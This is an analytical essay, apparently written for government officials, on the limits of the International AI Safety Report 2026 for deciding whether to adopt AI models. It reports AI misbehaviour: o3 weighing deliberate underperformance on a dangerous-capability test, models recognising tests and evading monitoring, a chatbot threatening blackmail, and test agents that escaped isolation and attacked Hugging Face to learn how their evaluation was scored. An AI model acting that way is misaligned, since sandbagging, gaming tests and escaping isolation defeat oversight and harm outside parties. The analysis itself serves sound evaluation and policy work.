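Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could become another source of shared bias. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues reproduce o3's written reasoning from one such test, in which researchers gave it questions about dangerous capabilities and warned that a high score might lead to the removal of its knowledge. The reasoning included the question of whether to do badly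 on purpose. In another test, the tasks made no sense, and the written reasoning included the possibility that they were a test.

These results come from artificial situations, and Bengio and colleagues write that models don't consistently show such behaviour in real use. They still warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Newer tests that try to catch the behaviour have reduced it but not eliminated it, and penalising it can teach models to evade monitoring instead.

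The problem weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. In an invented example, 20% of models have a dangerous capability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't, so a model that passes has a 2.6% chance of having the capability. If some models hide the capability, so that the test detects it in only 60% of the models that have it, that chance rises to 9.5%, nearly four times as high. When the test does report the capability, the chance that the model has it falls only from 82% to 75%.

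A ministry should therefore give more weight to a statement that a model did something dangerous in a test than to one that testers found no sign of danger. An alarming result can still be wrong, because models sometimes score well by exploiting loopholes or because the test questions were in their training data.

The Report cites the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both for its finding about novices and weapons and for its finding that models recognise tests. This overlap is a further reason not to take a lack of definitive evidence as proof of safety, and it makes the companies' decision to add safeguards anyway look sensible. It doesn't show that either model held back in its biological tests.

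### When independent testers lose access

Independent testers need a developer's permission to test a model before release. UK AISI relies on access that developers give voluntarily, and most of the leading developers are American. That access became uncertain in September 2026.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

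A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them (Reuters, in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either the American review of Astra came before the British test or the policy had exceptions. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

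On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its position. Reuters relayed the report the same day in a story carried by The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

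These reports describe a request to the companies rather than a legal ban, and none of them gives the date it began. The first news that the request had ended came only 17 days after the first news of the request itself. If the request also explains why UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted nearly six weeks. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is.

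The interruption came too late to affect the 2026 edition, but a longer one could leave a later edition with little evidence except developers' cards and whatever the US government chose to publish. UK AISI can make up for some missed tests after a model's public release, when it can use the model like any other customer. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released that model only to approved partners.

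## Why the Report gives no verdict on a particular model

The 2026 edition may well name the model an official is considering, but it does not conclude whether that model is fit for a clinic or a tax office. Many of the Report's results began as measurements of one model or a handful of models. The Report generalises them into statements about "leading systems", which help readers understand the technology. An official judging one product has to work out what those statements imply about it, without some of the necessary detail.

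### How results lose their names

In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In one passage, Bengio and colleagues give two examples of such systems, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased, experimental model from OpenAI, both specialised in mathematics. The next section credits "models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI", which solved five of the six problems. The list of key developments at the front of the Report credits "leading AI systems". All three versions are accurate, but an education ministry that read only the list might assume that any leading system it licensed for schools could do mathematics at gold-medal level.

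The same thing happens in the biological section. The main text names OpenAI's o3 as the model that beat most experts in the virology study, but the box of key information, which a busy official is most likely to read, mentions only "a recent model". Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues refer to a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user as "one leading general-purpose AI chatbot".

Charts can also hide differences between models. One chart shows how AI has improved on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. It gives the best score any system had achieved on each test by each date, so different companies' models may account for different parts of a line. The chart could therefore show AI matching experts on every test even if no single model matched them on all of the tests.

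Other people's summaries of the Report may omit even more. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins says that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. In the Report, that estimate applies to software tasks. The length of task also depends heavily on the success rate. The best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. An official who read the law firm's sentence in a briefing could easily think it applied to benefit claims.

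For a deployment decision, the most important losses are these:

- **Version.** "A recent model" could be any of dozens, and the ministry may be looking at its successor.
- **Configuration.** ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with web access and other components. Some models also do better when they have more computing power for each answer, so the same model can perform differently in two products.
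- **Safeguards.** The AI in Anthropic's trial on biological weapons lacked the safeguards that the product on sale has.
- **Language.** One evaluation in 83 languages found much lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. The general finding doesn't tell an official which of two candidates copes better with Amharic.
- **Conditions of the test.** A chart of prompt injection attacks, which hijack an AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page or document, gives success rates within ten attempts. The developers reported these rates for models that had just come out. A patient attacker can try more than ten times.

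An official can often find these details by following the references, but that means reading the original papers, which the Report was supposed to make less necessary.

### Where the Report names models

The Report names models for several purposes, but not to judge whether to buy them. One table lists examples of each type of general-purpose AI. Its language systems, listed without scores, include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Swiss model Apertus. A ministry should not treat inclusion in this table as an endorsement.

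Another table is more useful to a buyer because it shows how people can access different models, which helps to establish where the data go. For example, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are available for download, while users reach Claude 4 through its developer's interface.

The Report also gives test results for named models. GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored about 20%. This is close to a product comparison, since the same organisation tested both, but few ministries need a model for research-level mathematics.

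A chart in the section on loss of control shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o performed on tasks relevant to copying themselves. Both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks. The accompanying text says that "current models" cannot reliably complete key steps. By then, however, both developers had released newer models, including the two in the table of examples. The chart does not show whether the statement was also true of those models, though it may well have been.

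### The cyberattack section and a test of one model

A test of one model gives a ministry a different kind of evidence than the Report does. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described how an Anthropic model performed on hacking tests. According to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier models on the same tests.

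In the main test, Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

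UK AISI's staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. UK AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

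The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

Ten attempts are also very few, so with 3 successes the true success rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in May, completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on the first simulation could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because no model had completed that simulation before. A result for the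 named model can therefore still mislead a ministry that doesn't check which version was tested.

The cyberattack section of the 2026 edition covers more ground in less detail:

| | Cyberattack section of the 2026 edition | UK AISI's April evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems in general | One version of one model |
| Complete attacks | AI cannot reliably carry out long attacks, and nobody has reported a fully autonomous one in the real world | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded in a simulation |
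| Comparison of models | Best scores over time on four benchmarks | Mythos Preview against earlier models on the same tests |
| Real attackers | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, with an uncertain effect on the number and severity of attacks | Not tested |
| Defence | Restrictions on AI can hamper defenders as well as attackers | Organisations should install updates, control access and keep logs |

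The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because a model that completes an attack in three out of ten attempts is hardly reliable, and the attack was simulated. Still, an official who had read only the Report would probably have been surprised by UK AISI's result.

The Report is more useful than UK AISI's evaluation to a government that wants to know how criminals use AI and whether a ban on cyber-related requests would do more harm than good, but the evaluation is more useful for deciding how urgently to respond to Mythos Preview. Much of that response doesn't depend on whether the government buys the model, because a ministry that refuses it still needs to protect its network from people who use it or a similar model.

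A ministry can't learn from either source whether its own network would survive an attack. UK AISI does not discuss Anthropic's safeguards in its write-up, so the ministry can't tell how easily a criminal with an ordinary account could repeat the result. The sources also don't show whether Mythos Preview would be good at the work the ministry has in mind, such as checking old government software for bugs.

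High scores also don't show how much harm will follow. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. One such launch offers little reassurance, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a forecast of harm.

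### From the class to one model

Suppose a ministry has three models on its shortlist and reads in the Report that AI systems still make up facts. The finding is true of all three, so it raises the estimate of *p*, the probability of a serious failure, for each of them. Under the threshold rule, if this puts all three above the critical probability, the ministry should refuse them all. But if the finding adds the same amount to each estimate, it can't help the ministry rank the models.

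Test scores can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" when many models score close to the maximum, so that it no longer separates them well. For example, leading models score over 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate-level exam questions. A supplier may be truthful in advertising such a score, but its competitors could truthfully advertise similar ones.

Other findings apply to only some models. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 12 models meet a safety standard. A particular candidate has an 83% chance of meeting it only if the candidate resembles a random draw from the twelve. Ministries do not choose models at random. One may want the cheapest model, and another may need open weights so that it can keep its data on site.

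In the invented example, eight of the twelve models are closed and all eight meet the standard, while only two of the four open-weight models do. A ministry that will consider only open-weight models should start from 50%, but should not put much trust in that figure because it is based on four models. A model that was not among the twelve, such as a small one that a local firm has adapted, might do better or worse than either figure suggests.

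How officials should adjust the Report's findings for an open-weight model depends on the finding. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones on a general index of capabilities, so an open-weight model may not yet have a dangerous ability that the Report warns of in leading systems. Where the Report describes safeguards that work fairly well, however, an open-weight model may be worse than average, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove them.

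### Why a class finding can still be the best place to start

A supplier may offer a ministry a model so new that nobody outside the company has tested it. Studies of other models still provide some evidence about how it might behave. In one study that the Report cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A health ministry with no other evidence would do better to start from a figure like that than from the supplier's assurance that its chatbot is safe, even if the study used different models and questions.

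AI models may also be more alike than most competing products. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. They add that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. If models do share vulnerabilities, a weakness that researchers have found in ten of them is quite likely to exist in an eleventh.

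The starting estimate matters most when the ministry can afford only a small test of its own. Suppose a model that meets the invented standard passes the ministry's test 90% of the time, and one that does not meet it passes 30% of the time. The chance that a candidate meets the standard then changes as follows:

| Starting estimate | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (random draw from all twelve) | 94% | 42% |
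| 50% (open-weight models only) | 75% | 13% |

An open-weight candidate that passes is still a worse bet, at 75%, than an untested model drawn at random. An official who considered only the pass, and not the finding about open-weight models as a class, would miss this.

This argument works better for persistent weaknesses, such as invented facts, than for limits on what AI can do. Developers build a new model to be better than older ones, so it is not a random draw from them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that faster trend too, so an official who had used it to predict what either model could do would have guessed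 too low.

### Stated and likely reasons for the absence of verdicts

The stated reasons come from the Report's mandate. Its writers produce no new material and make no policy recommendations, so they cannot test a model to settle a question. Bengio and colleagues also want policymakers to be able to act on their own communities' values and needs, and they note that the level of risk people accept may vary between regions. One country could reasonably buy a model that another refuses, even if both agreed on every fact about it.

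The mandate rules out advice such as "do not buy this model", but it doesn't obviously rule out a table comparing named models' published error rates in a language such as Swahili, because the table wouldn't recommend anything. Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they haven't compiled one, so any further reason would be a guess.

Politics is one likely reason. The Expert Advisory Panel has nominees from China, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whose AI developers compete with one another. The United States produced more notable models in 2024 than the rest of the world combined, but has no nominee on the 2026 panel. If the Report ranked models, several nominees would have a national company to defend, and others might suspect that the panel's membership had influenced the result. However, the nominees have no veto, and the Report has already included unflattering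 results about several companies' models.

Lack of access to closed models is probably another reason, but it can't be the only one, because the Report also gives no verdict on DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and test.

The lack of an appeal procedure seems a better explanation. A company that lost government contracts because of a bad rating would want to see the evidence, reply to it and have its next version tested. The Report's published rules cover disagreements among panel members but not complaints from developers. Because no Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 edition, a bad rating for DeepSeek would have looked unfair even if it was correct. Organisations that judge products need procedures for such complaints, but the Report's team reviews research and has had little reason to create them.

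### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects than the first edition, which in 2025 included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, he and his team limited the new edition to "emerging risks". They want it to complement work on broader concerns, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

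This leaves out subjects that a ministry needs, though it may be a sensible division of labour between international bodies. Privacy is the clearest case, since where the data go was central to Italy's and Australia's decisions on DeepSeek. Bias affects how a ministry judges failures, because an average error rate of 3% may be acceptable for a benefits system, but not if most of the errors fall on one ethnic group. A ministry that publishes AI-generated text or images needs to know about copyright, and one that runs a model in its own data centre will have to pay for the electricity.

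The Report still mentions these subjects briefly. For example, it mentions an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. It also projects that by 2026 AI computation worldwide will need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland, but it discusses this mainly as a possible limit on AI's growth. Officials can find a fuller treatment in the 2025 edition, though its evidence is a year older.

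The subjects the Report kept are more useful for some decisions than for others. Biological weapons are a serious matter for a government considering whether to restrict a powerful new model, but they have little to do with whether a clinic's chatbot gets doses wrong. The section on reliability is more useful for that. The edition also gives some help with languages and safeguards, but a ministry has to work out for itself who will use the system and what the alternative is.

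A ministry may see even a relevant finding differently from the Report. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a risk that nobody can recall an open-weight model, even a dangerous one. But this also protects a ministry that runs its own copy from having a foreign government switch off the service overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

The Report warns that risks may differ between countries, and some of its figures show how much. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. In one study, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The Report also calls for more research on how risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Until that research exists, an Ethiopian ministry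 should give the 12% score more weight than any global average, and put its own questions to the candidate model in Amharic.

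## The publication cycle set against model releases

The Report stops taking in new evidence about two months before publication, and each edition then has to last roughly a year while developers keep releasing new models. An official who opens the 2026 edition in December 2026 is reading about AI as it was at least a year earlier. That delay matters a great deal for some findings and hardly at all for others.

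### Cut-off and publication dates

Bengio says the writing period for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. The 2026 edition covers work published before December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the dates of the two Key Updates, the shorter reports between editions, in *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), but gives no cut-off for either.

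| Publication | Evidence cut-off | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 | Under 2 months |
| First Key Update | – | 15 October 2025 | – |
| Second Key Update | – | 25 November 2025 | – |
| 2026 edition | Start of December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About 2 months |

Two months is quick for a document with over 100 contributors and several rounds of review. Much of the review must happen before the cut-off, so a paper from late November 2025 probably had fewer critical readers than one from the spring.

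### How old the newest evidence is

Let *L* be the lag from cut-off to publication and *T* the interval between editions, both in months. The newest evidence in an edition, *t* months after publication, is

*L* + *t*

months old. If governments make their decisions evenly over the cycle, the average age is *L* + *T*/2. The maximum, just before the next edition comes out, is *L* + *T*.

The newest evidence in the 2026 edition was about 2 months old at publication. If the third edition follows after about 12 months, the same interval as between the first two, that evidence will be 8 months old on average between editions and 14 months old at most. A ministry that decides at the start of December 2026, ten months after publication, will have evidence from the report that is at least 12 months old.

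Most of the evidence is older than that, because researchers also need time to test a model and publish the results. The chart of prompt injection attacks in the 2026 edition, for example, ends with models from August 2025, so its newest results will be 16 months old in December 2026. The estimate that 46% of US workers use general-purpose AI dates from the middle of 2025.

By the same formula, halving the interval from twelve months to six would reduce the average age by three months, compared with one month for halving the lag from two months to one.

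### How fast the leading models change

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch's 2026 data, the median model to reach the top of the index stayed there for about seven weeks. That is shorter than the two months between cut-off and publication, so the best model at the cut-off had quite possibly lost first place before anyone could read the edition. The average age of 8 months covers about five seven-week periods, and the maximum of 14 months covers nearly nine. These counts are rough, because a few models may stay at the top much longer than the median.

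Scores on the index also rose. GPT-5 set a record of 150 in August 2025, before the cut-off, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Developers also release many models that set no record but still reach purchasing officers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single issue of an AI safety newsletter, covers new models from three companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

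A ministry can choose an older model, though. If it wants to run an open-weight model from early 2025 on its own computers, the 2026 edition may contain more evidence about that model than any earlier publication. The delay matters most when a government has to decide about a model in the week of its release, as the American officials did with Fable 5.

### A result that arrived too late for the 2025 edition

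The 2025 edition ran into this problem before it was published. After the writing period ended, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note at the front under his own name, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

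The note tells readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments. It names areas that o3 might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, but it does not revise any of the assessments. There was little basis for revising them, because only early test results were public and there was no information on how the model performed on open-ended tasks. Bengio wrote that nothing yet could confirm or rule out major new risks.

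This was a sensible repair, because in a page or two it warned officials which chapters to read with care. But an update written that quickly could include little beyond benchmark scores, since evidence about particular risks took longer to produce. The virology study of o3 appears in the 2026 edition, a year after Bengio warned that the benchmark results might matter for biological risks.

The 2026 edition has no such note, although one would have been useful. On 29 January 2026, five days before publication, the research organisation METR published a revised measurement of how fast AI is improving at software tasks, a trend the edition relies on in several places.

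### What the Key Updates were meant to repair

On the day the First Key Update came out, the lead writers explained their reasons for a faster format in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Their main example is reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these models were new and their implications were uncertain, but by October millions of people were using them every day. They add that people soon stop noticing such advances, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is changing.

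In those months, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25%. The share of a set of real software vulnerabilities that leading models could reproduce at the first attempt had risen from under 10% to almost 30%. Most of the improvement had come without larger training runs, so a government that tracked only the size of training runs could have missed it.

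Bengio and colleagues reported that effects on the labour market as a whole were still limited. On realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, AI succeeded less than 40% of the time, a much lower rate than an official who read only the benchmark scores would have expected.

The First Key Update covers capabilities and risks, and includes evidence that models may recognise a test and mislead the people running it. The Second Key Update covers safeguards and risk management. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, its main findings are that company safety frameworks are unevenly implemented and hard for outsiders to verify, and that safeguards have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks.

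The First Key Update appeared about 8.5 months after the 2025 edition. If its lag was also two months, which is a guess, it cut the average age of the evidence over the cycle from 8 months to about 5.5, and the maximum from 14 months to 10.5. The reduction applies only to the subjects the update covers, so an official interested in copyright, for example, still had to rely on evidence from 2024.

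The Second Key Update did less to keep the evidence current, because it came out only ten weeks before the full edition and about a week before that edition's cut-off. It may still have been useful to officials preparing for the summit in India. Bengio says in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the aim is to give decision-makers continual, timely updates ahead of the second edition.

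No Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. The Australian department still counted two Key Updates when it revised both of its pages on 1 June 2026, but this is weak evidence because it was counting updates since the 2025 edition. Without a new update, the 2026 edition has the full age given by the formula, which reaches 12 months at the start of December 2026 and keeps rising.

The current edition's evidence will keep aging until the third edition appears. The first two editions came out shortly before the summits in Paris and India. The next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, but the third edition may not be timed to it. The newest evidence in the current edition will be 14 months old if the third appears in early February 2027, and 18 months old if it appears at the start of June. A ministry planning a purchase for the spring of 2027 shouldn't count on having a new edition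 by then.

### Capability findings that newer evidence overtook

Bengio and colleagues write in their list of key developments that AI agents can now reliably do some coding jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier the limit was below 10 minutes. "Reliably" means in 80% of attempts. The press release for the same edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead mentions tasks of "multiple hours". The two are compatible because the best systems succeeded about half the time on tasks of just over two hours. The half-hour figure is directly comparable with a later one only if both use the same success rate.

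The half hour comes from METR's research. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, records which tasks an AI system completes, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, called its 80% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At that rate, a horizon of half an hour in December 2025 would grow to about 3.6 hours by December 2026. At the 2026 edition's rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow to about 1.6 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, but they use the same success rate as the Report.

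Direct measurements of the 50% horizon also rose faster than the edition's trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision of 29 January, changed the set of tasks. On the new tasks GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, whereas the Report gives just over two hours for what is probably the same model. Part of the difference between old and new figures therefore comes from the change of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the edition, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

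The seven-month doubling time describes the whole period since 2019 fairly well, and METR's revised figures give a similar result for those years. But METR found that the 50% horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, an acceleration that the six-year average does not show.

Forecasts in the edition have also aged. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 75% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the benchmark's hardest tier, which consists of research-level problems. The old and new scores are hard to compare exactly because the two sets of problems differ and Epoch AI had corrected many faulty ones in the meantime. Still, a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems has presumably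 passed the level that the experts thought might take until 2030.

The warnings published with these findings have dated less than the findings themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and that METR's tasks lack the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects. Neither warning depends on how long the tasks are. An agent that fails one in five four-hour tasks still needs somebody to check its work, and the checking may take longer than it did for shorter tasks.

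### Cyberattacks without a human in charge

The cyberattack section states that AI systems cannot yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously and that nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network, which cast doubt on the first claim. An incident in July undermined the second claim.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

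People had set up the hacking exercise, so whether the attack was "fully" autonomous is debatable. But it hit a real company, and no human attacker directed it. A ministry that copied the Report's sentence into a risk assessment in February would have needed to correct the assessment by August.

The section's findings on real attackers and on defence are less outdated. The July incident does not contradict them, because it involved no criminals and provides little evidence of how common such attacks are.

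### Loss of control, by the Report's own definition

The Hugging Face incident also tests a more reassuring statement in the 2026 edition, that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Whether the incident shows this statement to be false depends on how "loss of control" is defined, even though newspapers described the agents as "rogue".

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from cases in which AI merely behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

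The first part of the definition arguably applied for about a week. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The second part is harder to satisfy, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew, and nothing suggests that this was impossible or extremely costly. By the Report's definition, the incident was a serious failure of oversight but not a loss of control.

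Bengio and colleagues' reasons for their verdict are more out of date than the verdict. They write that the worrying behaviours had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory settings, and that models which showed them usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The July incident also began in a test, but it reached a real company, and the developer was slow to notice its own part in it. They also write that agents fail on long tasks and lose track of their progress, which is less true of models with time horizons of 12 or 16 hours. Finally, they argue that loss of control would require several capabilities at once, over long periods and in the real world. The agents in the July incident combined hacking, coordination and bypassing their isolation, although only for a few days.

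Capability is only one of the Report's three conditions. The others are a tendency to use it against human control and a setting that gives the AI an opportunity to do so. The setting in July was clearly favourable, because the agents' task was to hack. The evidence about their tendencies is less worrying. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, which is a dangerous way to pursue a good score but not an attempt to escape human control.

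At the launch, Bengio was more worried than the verdict alone might suggest. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. An official in December 2026 can still cite the Report's verdict, but should add that the margin of safety behind it has probably shrunk.

### Findings that held

The same incident also supports Bengio and colleagues' finding in the 2026 edition that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. The agents attacked an outside company to learn how their test was scored, an extreme example that made the finding more obviously true in August than it had been in February.

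The finding on safeguards has also held up. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards as better than before but still open to attack, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June 2026 is consistent with both points. Outside testers had found no broad jailbreak before the launch, but officials apparently learned of a narrow one soon afterwards. Bengio told Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them, a claim the Fable 5 case neither confirms nor refutes.

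The 2026 edition reports no effect on total employment but some decline among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached much the same conclusion in August in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper updates an earlier study, so it shows that the pattern persisted in newer data, not that a different method gives the same result. The finding could still change quickly if firms began to replace staff on a large scale.

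In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI restated the evidence dilemma almost unchanged, warning in a preliminary report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio co-chairs that panel too. Stronger confirmation comes from the previous months, when officials had to decide about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before much public evidence existed.

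### Which kinds of finding age fast

Measurements of what the best AI can do age fastest. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a measurement that is *a* months old is too low by a factor of

2^(*a*/*d*)

With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the factor is nearly 4 at the average age of 8 months, about 7 after a year, and about 10 at the maximum age of 14 months. With the seven-month doubling time in the 2026 edition, the factor after a year is 3.3. The formula works for quantities without a ceiling, such as task length, but not for percentage scores, whose growth slows as they approach 100.

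Statements that something has not happened, or that AI cannot yet do it, are also easily outdated, but they can stay accurate for months and then become false in one day, as the statement about autonomous cyberattacks did. An official cannot tell from a statement's age whether this has happened. The only real check is to search for incidents since the cut-off, which takes an hour.

Findings that a danger exists hold up better as new models are released. Once researchers have shown that criminals use AI or that models can recognise a test, later models can make the problem more or less common, but they can't make the earlier observation untrue. When an old finding of this kind is wrong, it usually understates the danger. Reassuring findings about dangerous capabilities should therefore expire sooner than alarming ones.

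An older report tends to overstate the weaknesses of a newer model. According to the press release, for example, invented facts have become less common. A health ministry that applied an error rate from 2025 to a model from late 2026 might reject a system that was good enough. The ministry can safely assume that the next model it buys will still make mistakes, but it needs to test that model to find out how often. Similarly, the size of the performance gap between English and less widely used languages will probably change before English loses its advantage.

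Findings about people and institutions usually change slowly. Firms take years to reorganise work around a new tool, and the effects on jobs take even longer to show up in statistics. Healthcare AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training, according to Bengio and colleagues. An extra year matters little to an estimate like that, but a score for the best available model may already be wrong when the Report comes out.

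## Hedged findings and what an official can conclude from them

The International AI Safety Report hedges many of its findings, which can make even up-to-date ones hard to act on. A hedge is wording that limits the strength of a claim, such as "remains uncertain" or "could not rule out". Hedges have different causes, and an official who knows the cause of a hedge can often work out what the finding supports.

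### Why the writers hedge

Some findings are hedged because nobody has measured the harm properly. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". An official can conclude that these harms happen, but not how common they are. A police ministry could partly fill the gap for its own country by counting the cases it already has on file.

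In other areas, several studies exist but conflict. The evidence on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company, is "emerging but remains mixed". Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and some find no measurable effect. All of them could be right about different people, so it would be a mistake to average them into "no effect". Bengio and colleagues think the impact depends on the user, the design and the pattern of use. They also cite research suggesting that vulnerable people use AI more heavily, so loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. A youth ministry can conclude that companions probably don't affect everyone the same way, and should look for the study whose participants most resemble its own teenagers.

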